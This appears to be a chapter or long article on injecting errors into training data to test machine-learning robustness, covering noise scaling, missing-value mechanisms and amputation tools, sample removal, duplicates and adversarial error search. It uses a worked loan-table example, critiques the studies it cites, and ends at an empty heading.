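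Formulas for outliers also need checking. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) gives Pucktrick's range for high outliers as 3 to 5 standard deviations, without mentioning the mean. For incomes with a mean of €40,000 and a standard deviation of €20,000, this formula would produce high outliers of €60,000 to €100,000, only one to three standard deviations above the mean. Low outliers would be −€100,000 to −€60,000, which a simple check for negative values would reject. Adding the mean to both ranges places the outliers the intended 3 to 5 standard deviations from it.

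A unit or scaling error can do less harm when it affects every row than when it affects only some. If every income in both the training and test sets is ten times too high, standardising the column removes the error. If all the training incomes are too high but the test incomes are correct, the model will treat every test income as very low. If only 10% of the training incomes are too high, the column contains two scales, and the inflated values distort the mean and standard deviation used in preprocessing.

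### Scaling noise by the mean or by the spread

The effect of a fixed amount of noise depends on the scale of the feature. Hasan and Chu (2022), in *Noise in Datasets*, added Gaussian noise with variances of 0.5 and 0.7 to ten tabular datasets, without stating that they had first put the features on a common scale. Noise with a variance of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.71, which would be trivial for an income in euros but would overwhelm a feature that runs from 0 to 1. They also found that performance hardly changed between the two settings. The average score of a random forest, for example, went from 0.77 to 0.76. But the two settings were similar, since raising the variance from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the standard deviation by only 18%.

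Budach and colleagues instead scaled the noise by each feature's mean. For each row, they drew a random number *X* from a normal distribution and added *X* × mean to the value. They defined the variance of *X* as the pollution level λ, but then wrote that λ determines the standard deviation. The two definitions agree only when λ is 0 or 1. At λ = 0.1, the standard deviation of *X* is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 if λ is the variance, more than three times what it is if λ is the standard deviation.

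The mean is the larger problem. The table below uses invented but plausible loan features and λ = 0.1 to compare both readings with noise scaled by the feature's own standard deviation. Each of the last three columns gives the standard deviation of the added noise.

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean-scaled, λ as s.d. | Mean-scaled, λ as variance | Scaled by feature's s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
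| Income | €40,000 | €20,000 | €4,000 | €12,649 | €2,000 |
| Age | 40 years | 10 years | 4 years | 12.6 years | 1 year |
| Year of application | 2015 | 3 years | 202 years | 637 years | 0.3 years |
| Monthly change in bank balance | €0 | €500 | €0 | €0 | €50 |

Noise scaled to each feature's mean makes the year of application meaningless at the first step of the schedule but leaves the change in bank balance unchanged even at the last step. If the tester standardises the table before perturbing it, every numeric feature has a mean of zero, so the procedure adds no noise.

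When noise is scaled by the mean, the result can also depend on the choice of unit. A temperature column with a mean of 10°C has a mean of 50°F. If the noise has a standard deviation of λ times the mean, then at λ = 0.1 that standard deviation is 1°C for the Celsius column and 5°F, or about 2.8°C, for the Fahrenheit column. Scaling by the column's standard deviation gives the same physical noise in both units.

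Budach and colleagues used the same method for numeric targets, where they explained that dividing by the mean makes levels more comparable between datasets. That works reasonably well for positive quantities whose errors grow with their size, such as prices, but the standard deviation is the safer default for a mixed table. A low setting may have meant heavy noise in some columns of German Credit, so the early drop in their neural network's score on that dataset should be interpreted with some caution.

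A few very high incomes can inflate the standard deviation, so the tester may prefer the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) divided by 1.35, which equals the standard deviation when the data is normally distributed. For strongly skewed columns, adding noise to the logarithm of each value makes the errors proportional to the values. Ages need rounding to whole years. Cutting off impossible values, such as negative incomes, makes the data more believable but shifts the column's average, so the tester should record how many values it affects.

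### Categories, text and swapped cells

Categorical values usually can't be made slightly wrong in the way numbers can, so the main control is usually the share of cells changed. Budach and colleagues replaced a chosen percentage of categorical values with a different category picked at random, but they altered every numeric value. A setting of 0.2 therefore changed a fifth of the categorical values and all of the numeric ones, and a model's response could come from either kind of change.

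Uniform replacement distorts rare categories most, just as symmetric label noise distorts small classes. Suppose 640 of the 800 training applicants are employed, 120 are self-employed and 40 are unemployed. Replacing 20% of the entries with one of the other two categories, each equally likely, leaves about 108 applicants recorded as unemployed, and about 76 of those records (70%) are false. Choosing replacements in proportion to how common each category is reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

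Typos can also corrupt categories. Chandler and colleagues give the example of typing "j" instead of the neighbouring key "h". Replacing one category with another gives the model false information, while a typo usually creates a category that appears at most once or twice in the training data. Many methods therefore treat "self-emplojed" more like a missing value than a wrong one, unless the preprocessing corrects spelling or compares parts of words.

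Inconsistent spellings, such as "New York", "NYC" and "NY", keep the meaning but split one category into several. Budach and colleagues created such spellings by adding a number to the end of the original value. The tester sets the share of entries to change and the number of spellings per category.

With two spellings per category, this procedure produces the most inconsistency when it changes half of the entries, because each spelling then appears equally often. Changing all of them makes the column consistent again, under new names. The training data would then contain only "New York1", so a model tested on clean data would never have seen "New York" and could learn nothing from the column that applies to the test set.

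Values can be swapped within a row or between rows. A clerk may type an applicant's age in the loan-amount box and the loan amount in the age box, which often produces impossible values. Someone may also swap incomes between applicants, for instance by sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others. The column still contains the same incomes, so summary statistics such as its mean and spread won't reveal the error, but the affected rows no longer pair applicants' incomes with their own repayment records.

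### Images: severity and share

For images, the severity of the corruption is the size control and the proportion of damaged pictures is the share. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the two separately on CIFAR-10, using three types of corruption:

| Corruption | Setting | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
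|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Share of pixels turned to minimum or maximum | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Gaussian blur | Width of the blur (standard deviation) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The amount of damage that "moderate" stands for varies between rows. The salt-and-pepper values came from earlier work, the blur values were adapted from another study, and the Gaussian values were chosen so that the images looked about equally degraded. The effect of a noise level also depends on the pixel scale. A level of 0.5 is half the full range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but almost invisible if they run from 0 to 255. For compression, the tester can save each image as a JPEG at a fixed quality setting, such as 50, 25 or 10, and reload it. In each case the tester should apply the corruption before any normalisation and record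 what happens to pixel values outside the valid range.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues applied each corruption at each severity to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the 45,000 training images. They trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image-recognition network) ten times in each condition and tested it on clean images and on a test set with that corruption in every image.

Training on only undamaged images gave an accuracy of about 25% on images with strong salt-and-pepper noise and about 20% on strongly blurred images. Damaging 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91% on the noisy images and above 80% on the blurred ones. Most of the gain came from damaging the first 10%, or 4,500 images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues concluded that 10% noisy data is enough to improve robustness substantially, with minimal effect on accuracy on clean images.

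Whether the claim about clean images holds depends on the type of damage and the share of images damaged. With salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92% across the whole range. With moderate and strong blur, it dropped, apparently by around 20%, as the share of blurred images grew. A test that used only salt-and-pepper noise or stopped at a 10% share would have missed this drop.

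The corrupted test images had the same type and severity of damage as the corrupted training images, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on some blurred images can handle noisy ones. The 10% figure comes from one network and one dataset, so it may not hold for others.

### Why damaged data can help

Corrupted test data resembles corrupted training data more closely than it resembles clean training data. A network trained only on sharp pictures can rely on fine texture, which blur removes. If some training pictures are blurred, the network also has to use coarser shapes, which remain visible.

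A small regression example shows the same trade-off exactly. Let the target equal one feature *x* plus some unpredictable variation, and let *x* have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The perturbation adds independent noise with a variance of τ² to the feature. With enough data, the least-squares slope is

slope = 1 / (1 + τ²),

so it is 1 on clean data and 0.5 when τ² = 1. The model trained on noisy data gives the feature less weight because the recorded values are less reliable. The average squared error, beyond the unpredictable part, is then:

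| | Clean test data | Noisy test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data (slope 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on noisy data (slope 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The perturbation makes the model worse on clean data and halves its excess error on noisy data.

Adding errors to training features can occasionally improve results on clean test data. A flexible model that memorises details of a small training set may do better when noise makes those details harder to learn. This effect, a form of regularisation, is usually modest, so a large gain on clean data is a reason to check the experiment.

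### Software for adding errors

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines 35 types of error and error indicators in tables, far more than most tools can produce. The tools also differ in how they choose which cells to damage:

| Tool | Error types | Choice of cells | Existing data needed? | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Rule violations, typos, duplicates, outliers, bogus or empty values | Cells where a change breaks a stated rule, or random cells | Yes, a clean relational database | Paper from 2015 |
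| Jenga | Missing and swapped values, scaling errors, noise | Random or dependent on the data | Yes | Paper from 2021 |
| REIN's error injection | Keyboard typos, missing values, swapped cells, Gaussian noise | A set share of cells for each type | Yes | Paper from 2023, still in use in 2025 |
| Pucktrick | Noise, outliers, duplicates, missing values, wrong labels | A percentage of the rows that meet the user's conditions | Yes | New version in 2025 |
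| tab_err | Added amounts, outliers, wrong units, typos, garbled characters and others | Random, or dependent on another column or the same one | Yes | Release 0.2.1 in December 2025 |
| GouDa | About 20, from misspellings to contradictory records | Random | No | Version 2.0 described in 2026 |
| TableEG | Outliers, missing values, rule violations, pattern violations | A language model chooses | Yes, a clean table | Paper and code from 2025 |

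The last column is only a first indication of whether the code still runs, since a recent paper does not guarantee that it does. For tab_err, piwheels' *tab-err* page lists five releases between November 2024 and December 2025.

Most of these tools were designed for purposes other than comparing learning methods. BART was designed to test data-cleaning software, so it focuses on breaking stated rules, such as "one postcode belongs to one city". *PuckTrick* (Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu, 2025) is meant to add errors to synthetic data that would otherwise be unrealistically clean. REIN's procedure is convenient for a quick standard test. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare error detectors on ten datasets, with errors in 10, 20 and 30% of cells.

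GouDa generates a new table and a copy with errors added, so it suits a tester who has no usable data. A bank that wants to test its own loan table would first have to describe every column and relationship so that GouDa could generate a similar table. Restat and colleagues also examined real errors at a pharmaceutical and diagnostics company. They found that 11.5% of entries were wrong in one system but only 0.1% in another, which suggests that even a single organisation may have no typical error rate.

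TableEG is designed to generate realistic errors. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise BART for changes people seldom make, such as turning "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX". To create TableEG, they trained the language model LLaMA3.1-8B on human-annotated errors from real tables. It might replace the film's title with that of another real film, or change a running time of 142 minutes to 521. Error detectors performed about as well on its output as on real errors in nearly all their datasets. The user sets the overall error rate and the mix of error types, but the model picks the cells, so TableEG is better suited to a final check with realistic errors than to testing how the placement of errors affects learning.

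### Separating the type of error from its placement

The tab_err library matches the distinction between error type and error mechanism most closely. Its "error model" combines a mechanism, a type and the percentage of a column to damage. The mechanism first produces a mask, a table of true and false values marking the cells to change. The error type then alters only the marked cells. The tester can therefore keep the wrong-unit error and the 10% rate fixed while changing the placement. The library can place errors completely at random (ECAR), at random (EAR), where the chance of an error depends on another column such as employment status, or not at random (ENAR), where it depends on the value itself.

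Chandler and colleagues note that this generalises the standard theory of missing data by treating a missing value as one type of error. They also provide some evidence that the placement of errors matters. An automatic cleaning method found about 65% of the errors under each of the three mechanisms, but cleaning improved the performance of a model trained afterwards by a median of 3.5% under EAR, 2.9% under ENAR and only 0.7% under ECAR, so testing with purely random errors alone would have made the method look nearly useless.

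The documentation for tab_err describes the EAR class as "completely at random", apparently a copying mistake, so the tester should check the mask before using it. Comparing error rates between self-employed and other applicants would show which mechanism produced the mask.

If the bank has a sample of known errors, it can also estimate which mechanism to imitate. *MechDetect* (2025) does this by testing how well the data predicts where the errors are. In Chandler and colleagues' trial on numeric columns, the method correctly identified ECAR in 94% of cases and EAR in 99%, but ENAR in only 73%.

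### A credit-risk test with surprising gains

Maurino used Pucktrick on a public table of 32,581 loans, about 22% of them defaults. After cleaning and preparation, 28,637 rows and 14 features remained. He damaged only the training part of an 80:20 split, at levels of 30% and 50%, and trained common classifiers with default settings. For noise, outliers and missing values, he damaged one feature at a time and averaged the results, so a 30% setting touched only about 2% of all feature values. Some F1 scores at the 30% level were:

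| Model | Clean | Noise | Outliers | Duplicate rows | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.914 | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.624 |
| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.551 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.666 | 0.633 | 0.654 | 0.677 | 0.474 |
| Support vector machine | 0.165 | 0.426 | 0.319 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

(Both columns of Maurino's noise and outlier tables are headed 50%. The figures here assume that the first column is the 30% level.)

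Wrong labels harmed every model, as expected. But most other errors appeared to improve several models, and Maurino suggests that mild damage acted as regularisation. The results for duplicate rows make this explanation hard to accept. Linear discriminant analysis derives its decision boundary from the average and spread of the features in each class and from the class proportions. Copying random rows barely changes any of these, so it should not have raised the F1 score from 0.826 to 0.963. The increase seems more likely to come from a difference in how the clean and damaged datasets were prepared. The support vector machine's gains are also hard to interpret, since it found only 9% of defaults even with clean training data.

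Comparing the damaged datasets with each other avoids the questionable baseline. The F1 score fell from the lower noise level to the higher one for eight of the nine models in the tables, all except k-nearest neighbours. More noise therefore generally did more harm, despite the apparent gains over clean data.

The effect of noise also differs greatly between features, which the averages don't show. Noise in income alone reduced the F1 score of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, from 0.416 to 0.116, while its average score across all features at the same noise level was 0.403. The bank would want to know this before relying on self-reported incomes.

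A tester can check the baseline by running the clean table through the error-adding software with the error rate set to zero, then preprocessing it and training on it in the same way as the damaged copies. If the score differs from the clean baseline by more than it varies between random seeds, something other than the added errors is affecting the results.

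## Removing values and whole samples

When deleting values, the tester chooses only how many to delete and the mechanism that selects them, because a deletion, unlike added noise, has no size to set.

### Three missingness mechanisms

Statisticians sort the possible rules into three mechanisms, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*. Suppose that only the income column has gaps. Let *M* = 1 if an applicant's income is missing, let *y*_mis be that income, and let *y*_obs be the applicant's values in all the other columns. Zhang (2023), in *How to generate missing data for simulation studies*, distinguishes the mechanisms by what the probability of a gap depends on:

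- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(*M* = 1 | *y*_obs, *y*_mis) = P(*M* = 1). The tester deletes each income with a probability of 20%, as if someone had spilled coffee on some of the forms.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(*M* = 1 | *y*_obs, *y*_mis) = P(*M* = 1 | *y*_obs). The tester deletes 65% of the incomes of the 120 self-employed applicants and 12% of the other 680.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): the probability still depends on *y*_mis when *y*_obs is known. The tester deletes 35% of the incomes above the median and 5% of those below it, as if high earners had skipped the question.

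Each rule creates about 160 gaps. Under MCAR, the remaining incomes are a random sample of the original ones. The name "missing at random" is misleading, because MAR gaps are random only within groups defined by the other columns. If the self-employed earn more than other applicants, the average recorded income falls, but a method that accounts for employment status can correct for this. Under MNAR, the table usually doesn't contain the information needed to make such a correction.

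Whether a value is missing can also depend on the label. If most of the missing incomes belong to people who later defaulted, the mechanism in the training data is still MAR, because all the labels are observed. But a gap-filling method that uses only the features cannot correct for this dependence, and a model may learn to treat a missing income as a sign of default, which is useless on a test set with no missing values.

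MAR is harder to guarantee when several columns have gaps. *Bernoulli amputation* (Hofert, Jackson and Hagenbuch, 2026) defines it for a whole table. A given pattern of gaps must be equally likely for any two tables that agree on every value the pattern leaves visible. Suppose the tester deletes incomes according to employment status and then deletes some employment statuses too. For applicants who lose both, the income gap depends on a missing value, so the mechanism has become partly MNAR. The paper's working rule, that a gap is MAR if it depends only on columns other than its own, does not cover this case. The safe approach is to let MAR gaps depend only on columns that stay complete.

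### Multivariate amputation

Amputation is the deliberate removal of values from a complete table, the reverse of imputation, which fills gaps in. Schouten, Lugtig and Vink (2018), in *Generating missing values for simulation purposes*, developed a procedure that removes values from several columns together. On the loan table it could work like this:

1. List the missingness patterns, the sets of columns that disappear together. Pattern A removes income and employment status, as if the applicant had skipped a page. Pattern B removes only the number of dependants.
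2. Assign each row at random to one pattern. With frequencies of two thirds and one third, about 533 of the 800 rows become candidates for A and 267 for B. A candidate may still stay complete.
3. Compute a weighted score for each row from its standardised values: score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ. Suppose pattern A gives loan amount a weight of 2, age a weight of −1 and everything else zero. An applicant whose loan is one standard deviation above average and whose age is half a standard deviation below it scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5.
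4. Turn the score into a probability with a logistic curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + *b*)). The number *b* shifts the curve sideways. If the average *p* is below the requested rate, the tester raises *b*, and if it is above, lowers it. With *b* = −1.5, the applicant in step 3 has a 73% chance of losing both values.
5. For each row, draw a random number to decide whether the row loses the values in its pattern, then put the two groups back together.

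The weights determine the mechanism. If they are all zero, every candidate has the same probability and the gaps are MCAR. Weights on columns that stay complete produce MAR, and a weight on a column that the pattern removes produces MNAR. The tester can also replace the rising curve with one that targets low scores, average scores or both extremes.

The older practice was to remove values from one column at a time. Schouten and colleagues compared it with multivariate amputation on simulated tables of 1,000 rows and three correlated columns. They wanted half the rows to lose their values in two columns, with the probability depending on the third. Removing values one column at a time, at a 50% rate per column, left only 29% of rows missing both values. When the target was three columns, 19% of rows lost all three values. Multivariate amputation reached 50% in both cases.

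A tester can correct the rate for two columns by shifting the curve, but the gaps then bias the remaining values more. When the columns had a correlation of 0.5, the average of the remaining values was 0.233 too low after the shift, compared with 0.207 too low under multivariate amputation. This is probably because a row loses both values only if two separate draws each remove one, so the probability of losing both is the square of the curve, and the squared curve rises more steeply. With three columns, the same shift produced only 39% joint gaps.

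These results favour multivariate amputation, though the goal of all-or-nothing gaps suited it. The extra bias also mattered little once Schouten and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible estimates. The remaining error in the average was −0.007 with the shifted curve and −0.005 with multivariate amputation. For a perturbation test, a stronger reason to use multivariate amputation is that it delivers the requested rate.

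The same simulations show that the same missingness mechanism can cause very different amounts of bias. With identical MAR settings, the average of the remaining values was too low by 0.081 at a correlation of 0.2 and by 0.331 at a correlation of 0.8. If income is only weakly correlated with the columns that determine which values are missing, a MAR test is close to an MCAR test.

### Ampute and pyampute

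Schouten and colleagues released the procedure as the function ampute in the R package mice. The Python version, pyampute, keeps the settings for each pattern together, which makes it easier to change one pattern without changing the others. It also accepts a custom probability curve and mixtures of MAR and MNAR.

By default, ampute creates one pattern per column, so each incomplete row has a single gap, while pyampute creates one pattern that removes a random half of the columns. If the tester asks for gaps in 50% of the 800 loan rows and passes in only the ten features, ampute deletes 400 values (5% of all feature values) and pyampute deletes 2,000 (25%).

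Single-column patterns also limit how many values a column can lose. With ten patterns of equal frequency, each has 80 candidate rows, so no column can lose more than 10% of its values, however high the requested rate. To remove more, the tester has to put more columns into each pattern.

### Worked example: high earners withhold their income

Take four equally large groups of applicants, earning €20,000, €40,000, €60,000 and €80,000. With the loan table's mean of €40,000 and standard deviation of €20,000, their standardised incomes are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The tester gives income a weight of 1 and shifts the curve by −1:

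| Income | Standardised income | Score plus shift | Removal probability | Incomes left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 | 176 |
| €40,000 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 146 |
| €60,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| €80,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 54 |

On average, 40% of the incomes disappear. To find the expected mean of the rest, the tester weights each income by its probability of staying:

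(0.88 × (−1) + 0.73 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.27 × 2) / (0.88 + 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27) ≈ 0.07.

The original mean was 0.5, so the average recorded income falls from €50,000 to about €41,300. Removing 40% of the incomes completely at random (MCAR) would leave about 120 in each group, and the mean would stay at €50,000 apart from random variation.

Other shifts give the other levels of a schedule:

| Shift | Share removed | Mean of remaining incomes |
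|---|---|---|
| −2.23 | 20% | €45,800 |
| −1 | 40% | €41,300 |
| 0 | 60% | €37,200 |
| 1.23 | 80% | €33,300 |

An MNAR schedule therefore increases both the number of gaps and the distortion of the remaining values. An MCAR schedule with the same rates increases only the number of gaps, so running both shows how much of a decline in performance comes from the distortion.

### Gaps that occur together

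A simpler way to remove values is to delete 20% of each column separately. Hofert and colleagues explain why the result looks unlike most real tables. If each of the *d* values in a row is removed with probability *p*, independently of the others, the row loses all of them with probability *p*^*d*. If the gaps depend on each other, that probability can be as high as *p*.

Suppose two columns of the loan table are each missing 20% of their values. If the values are removed independently, about 32 of the 800 rows lack both. If the same applicants always skip both questions, 160 rows do. Independent removal also spreads the gaps over more rows. With 20% gaps in each of the ten features, only 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of rows, or about 86, stay complete. If all the gaps fell in the same rows, 640 would stay complete. Although the number of missing values is the same in both cases, a method that discards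 incomplete rows would seem useless in the first and hardly affected in the second.

Bernoulli amputation lets the tester choose how strongly the gaps in a row depend on each other, anywhere between these extremes. For each row, the program draws one number between 0 and 1 per column and deletes the value if the number exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is the column's gap rate. It draws the numbers from a copula, a joint distribution that makes them correlated without changing any column's gap rate. Zero correlation gives independent gaps, while full correlation with equal rates deletes either all the values in a row or none. The rate *p* can depend on the row's values, so the method can also produce MAR and MNAR gaps.

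Multivariate amputation produces only the patterns of gaps that the tester lists, and ten features allow 1,023 possible patterns. Bernoulli amputation can produce patterns that nobody listed. It can also link gaps across rows, for instance to imitate a computer failure that blanked a run of consecutive files. Hofert and colleagues illustrate it mainly on a table of 32 cars and on stock returns. They do not train any learning methods, so it remains open how often the choice between the two procedures would change a ranking of learning methods.

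### A design with 60 conditions

Restat, Tejkl and Störl (2025), in *MVIAnalyzer*, show what a full design can look like. Their software, built to compare ways of filling gaps, combines three settings:

- four patterns: univariate (one column), multivariate (several columns together), monotone (once one value is missing, so are all the later ones, as when people drop out of a long study) and general (scattered gaps)
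- three mechanisms: MCAR, MAR and MNAR
- five rates: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

This gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 conditions, which they generated with pyampute, leaving the target column complete. Few studies test such a wide range. Restat and colleagues cite a review of 111 publications from 2006 to 2017, in which about half considered only MCAR and few used rates above 50%. Testing every condition takes more computing time, since 60 conditions with five random seeds require 300 training runs for each combination of gap-filling method and classifier.

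Restat and colleagues removed values from an artificial seven-column table of people and found that the rate of missing values mattered most, while the mechanism made only a small difference. This is weak evidence that mechanisms are unimportant in general. They generated the table from clusters of similar people, so the other columns probably revealed a good deal about any missing value. Their figures for each mechanism also average over all rates and patterns, which can hide a large effect in a few conditions.

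Removing several values per row (the multivariate pattern) did more harm than removing one (the univariate pattern), but this comparison does not show whether the arrangement of gaps matters. The rate is the share of rows with gaps, so at the same rate the multivariate pattern deletes more values. Testing the effect of arrangement requires keeping the number of deleted values constant.

### How predictable are real gaps?

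Part of the case for going beyond MCAR comes from a census analysis by Zhu and colleagues. They used the other columns to predict which values were missing, and the F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the incomplete columns. They conclude that missing values are mostly systematic. Whether the F1 scores support this depends on how many cells were empty in each column and whether "empty" or "filled" counted as the positive outcome, which they do not report alongside the result.

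Always guessing the positive outcome, without looking at any data, gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π),

where π is the share of cells that are positive. This exceeds 0.9 whenever π is above about 82%. If "empty" was the positive outcome, a column with 90% gaps would score 0.95 even if its gaps were completely random. If "filled" was the positive outcome, any column with fewer than 18% gaps would pass. On the other hand, if "empty" was positive and only 10% of the cells were empty, blind guessing would score just 0.18 and a result above 0.9 would be impressive.

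The predictor may also have used gaps in other columns. If people without a job leave both occupation and industry blank, one gap predicts the other perfectly. This is good evidence that gaps in different columns are not independent, but it doesn't show that gaps depend on recorded values. Being able to predict gaps also can't distinguish MAR from MNAR, because the missing values are not available for comparison.

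Systematic gaps in census tables are still likely, but the 91% figure doesn't show how common they are. AUC would have been a better measure, since blind guessing scores 0.5 whatever the share of missing values.

### Filling the gaps is part of the test

Many learning methods cannot handle empty cells, so the experimenter has to fill the gaps or discard the affected rows before training. The degradation curve then depends on how the gaps are handled as well as on the classifier. In the high-earner example, filling each gap with the average of the remaining incomes would record all 146 missing incomes of €80,000 as about €41,300. Estimating each income from the loan amount and employment status might come much closer.

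In Schouten and colleagues' simulations, multiple imputation almost eliminated the bias from MAR gaps. Under MNAR, it helped more when the columns were more strongly correlated. It reduced the error in the average from −0.415 to −0.175 at a correlation of 0.8, but only to −0.401 at a correlation of 0.2.

Even two very similar filling methods can perform differently. Zhu and colleagues found that filling with the median did worse than filling with the mean in all their experiments on harmful gaps, and they point to columns with only two values as a reason. Suppose 440 of the 800 applicants own a home (1) and 360 do not (0), so the median is 1. If the tester deletes 100 of the ones, 340 ones and 360 zeros remain, and the median becomes 0. Filling with the median then records all 100 of those homeowners as non-owners. The mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.49, so filling with the mean gives each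 of them a value of 0.49.

Placeholder values, such as the −1 that Budach and colleagues used, are also a filling method. The effect of filling with zero depends on whether it happens before or after standardisation. In a column of incomes in euros, zero means no income, which can be an extreme value, but in a standardised column it is the mean, so filling with zero is mean imputation.

In Restat and colleagues' experiments, proper imputation gave macro F1 scores about 10% higher than filling with zeros or deleting incomplete rows, which did almost equally badly. Testers comparing classifiers should use the same filling method for all of them, or report each combination of classifier and filling method separately. Some decision trees can use incomplete rows directly. This advantage is worth measuring, but it doesn't mean that those trees make better use of the remaining values.

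### Removing whole samples

Discarding incomplete rows turns missing values into missing samples. Samples can also be absent from the start, for instance because a branch never sent in its files or because the bank has no repayment records for applicants it rejected. To imitate this, the tester deletes whole rows at random, by class or by subgroup:

```
for each training sample i:
    p = removal rate for the group that x[i] and y[i] belong to
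    with probability p:  delete row i
```

Random removal shows how much data a method needs. If the removal rate depends on the features or the label, the removal introduces selection bias. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a computer error in a gynaecological ward that excludes some female patients from a medical dataset.

How much harm this does depends largely on whether the removal changes the relationship between features and label. For applicants with given features,

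odds of default after removal = odds before × (share of defaulters kept / share of repayers kept).

Removing samples at random keeps the same share of both classes, so the odds of each class for a given set of features stay the same. Removing samples based only on their features also preserves these odds, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of some kinds of applicant.

Removing a larger share of one class than of the other changes the apparent odds for every applicant. If the tester deletes half of the 240 defaulters, the apparent odds of default halve. An applicant with a true risk of 60% (odds of 1.5) then appears to have a risk of 43% (odds of 0.75), so the model predicts repayment. The order of applicants from safest to riskiest stays the same, so AUC may hardly fall even though accuracy and F1 fall.

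Removal that depends on both a feature and the label can reverse a pattern. Suppose that 80 of the 120 self-employed applicants repaid and 40 defaulted, a default rate of 33%. If the tester deletes 60 of those who repaid, the default rate among the remaining self-employed applicants rises to 67%. This removes only 7.5% of the training data and raises the overall default rate from 30% to 32%.

Zhu and colleagues found that selection bias and wrong labels did more harm than missing values at the same error rate. In an employee table used to predict resignations, either error in 25% of rows pushed the AUC below 0.45 for every automated cleaning method tested. These were the worst error patterns a search could find, so they are weak evidence about typical selection bias. But an AUC below 0.5 means the model ranks people worse than chance, which a shortage of data alone would not normally cause.

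Methods that correct for unfairness gave mixed results. When Zhu and colleagues removed up to 10% of the Adult income data in a pattern chosen to make a logistic regression unfair, the gap in true positive rates between groups was 0.22. Reweighing, a standard correction that gives some samples more influence, widened the gap to 0.36. Fair Shift, a method designed for changes in the link between group and label, reduced it to 0.13. However, its F1 score was only 0.35, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary logistic regression on clean data.

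### The equal-size control

Any removal of rows makes the dataset smaller as well as possibly biased, and a lower score could come from either. To separate the two effects, the tester trains a further model on a control dataset of the same size, made by deleting the same number of rows at random. For the self-employed example, a second control is also useful:

| Training set | Rows | Self-employed who repaid | Self-employed who defaulted |
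|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 random rows removed | 740 | about 74 | about 37 |
| 60 random self-employed removed | 740 | about 40 | about 20 |
| 60 self-employed who repaid removed | 740 | 20 | 40 |

The difference in score between the first two rows of the table is the effect of having less data. The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of having fewer self-employed applicants, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of their false default rate. If the F1 scores were 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.66, for example, the smaller dataset would account for 0.01 of the total loss of 0.08, and the false default rate for 0.06.

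Each control needs several random draws, just as the damaged datasets do. The tester should also score the self-employed in the test set separately. They make up only about 15% of applicants, so a large error among them may barely change the overall result.

The same control is useful when the pipeline discards rows with missing values. If 320 rows have gaps, a model trained on the 480 complete rows should be compared with one trained on 480 rows drawn at random from the clean table. Under MCAR the two should score about the same, so a clear difference suggests that the complete rows are a biased sample.

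### Duplicated samples

Duplicating rows is the opposite error, and it mostly acts as extra weight on the copied rows. Copying random rows should change little, but copying rows from one class changes the odds in the same way as removing rows from the other. For example, if every defaulter appears twice, the odds of default in the data double.

Duplicates can do more damage by distorting the evaluation. If the tester copies rows before splitting the data, some copies end up in both the training and the test set, and a model that memorises its training data scores higher than it should. Splitting first keeps the test set clean, but the same problem can occur within the training set when a method holds back some rows to choose its settings. The tester can prevent this by keeping all copies of a row on the same side of that split. If the bank's real pipeline doesn't check for duplicates, it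 is also worth running the test without this safeguard, because the bad settings the method may choose are then part of the harm.

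## Searching for the most damaging errors

There are more than 10¹¹¹ ways to flip 80 of the 800 training labels in the loan table, and a test with five random seeds covers five of them. The average of the five scores is a fair estimate of how random errors at that rate usually affect the score, but it reveals little about the most harmful set of 80 flips.

Zhu and colleagues compared random errors with the most harmful ones they could find on the Adult income data, using a pipeline that repaired missing values and then trained a logistic regression. They deleted feature values at random in 10% of the training rows, repeated this 100 times and kept the worst result, an AUC of 0.85. When they instead searched for the most harmful rule for deleting values in the same share of rows, the AUC fell to 0.58. With 50% of rows damaged, the worst AUC from random deletion was still 0.85, while the search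 lowered it to 0.42.

Learning theory contains a similar contrast. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises the standard results. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate below one half, given enough data. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, instead assumed an adversary with unlimited computing power who can see everything the algorithm has done. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), this adversary may alter features as well as labels. No method can then guarantee an error rate far below the noise rate, however much data it has.

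### The contamination model and the breakdown point

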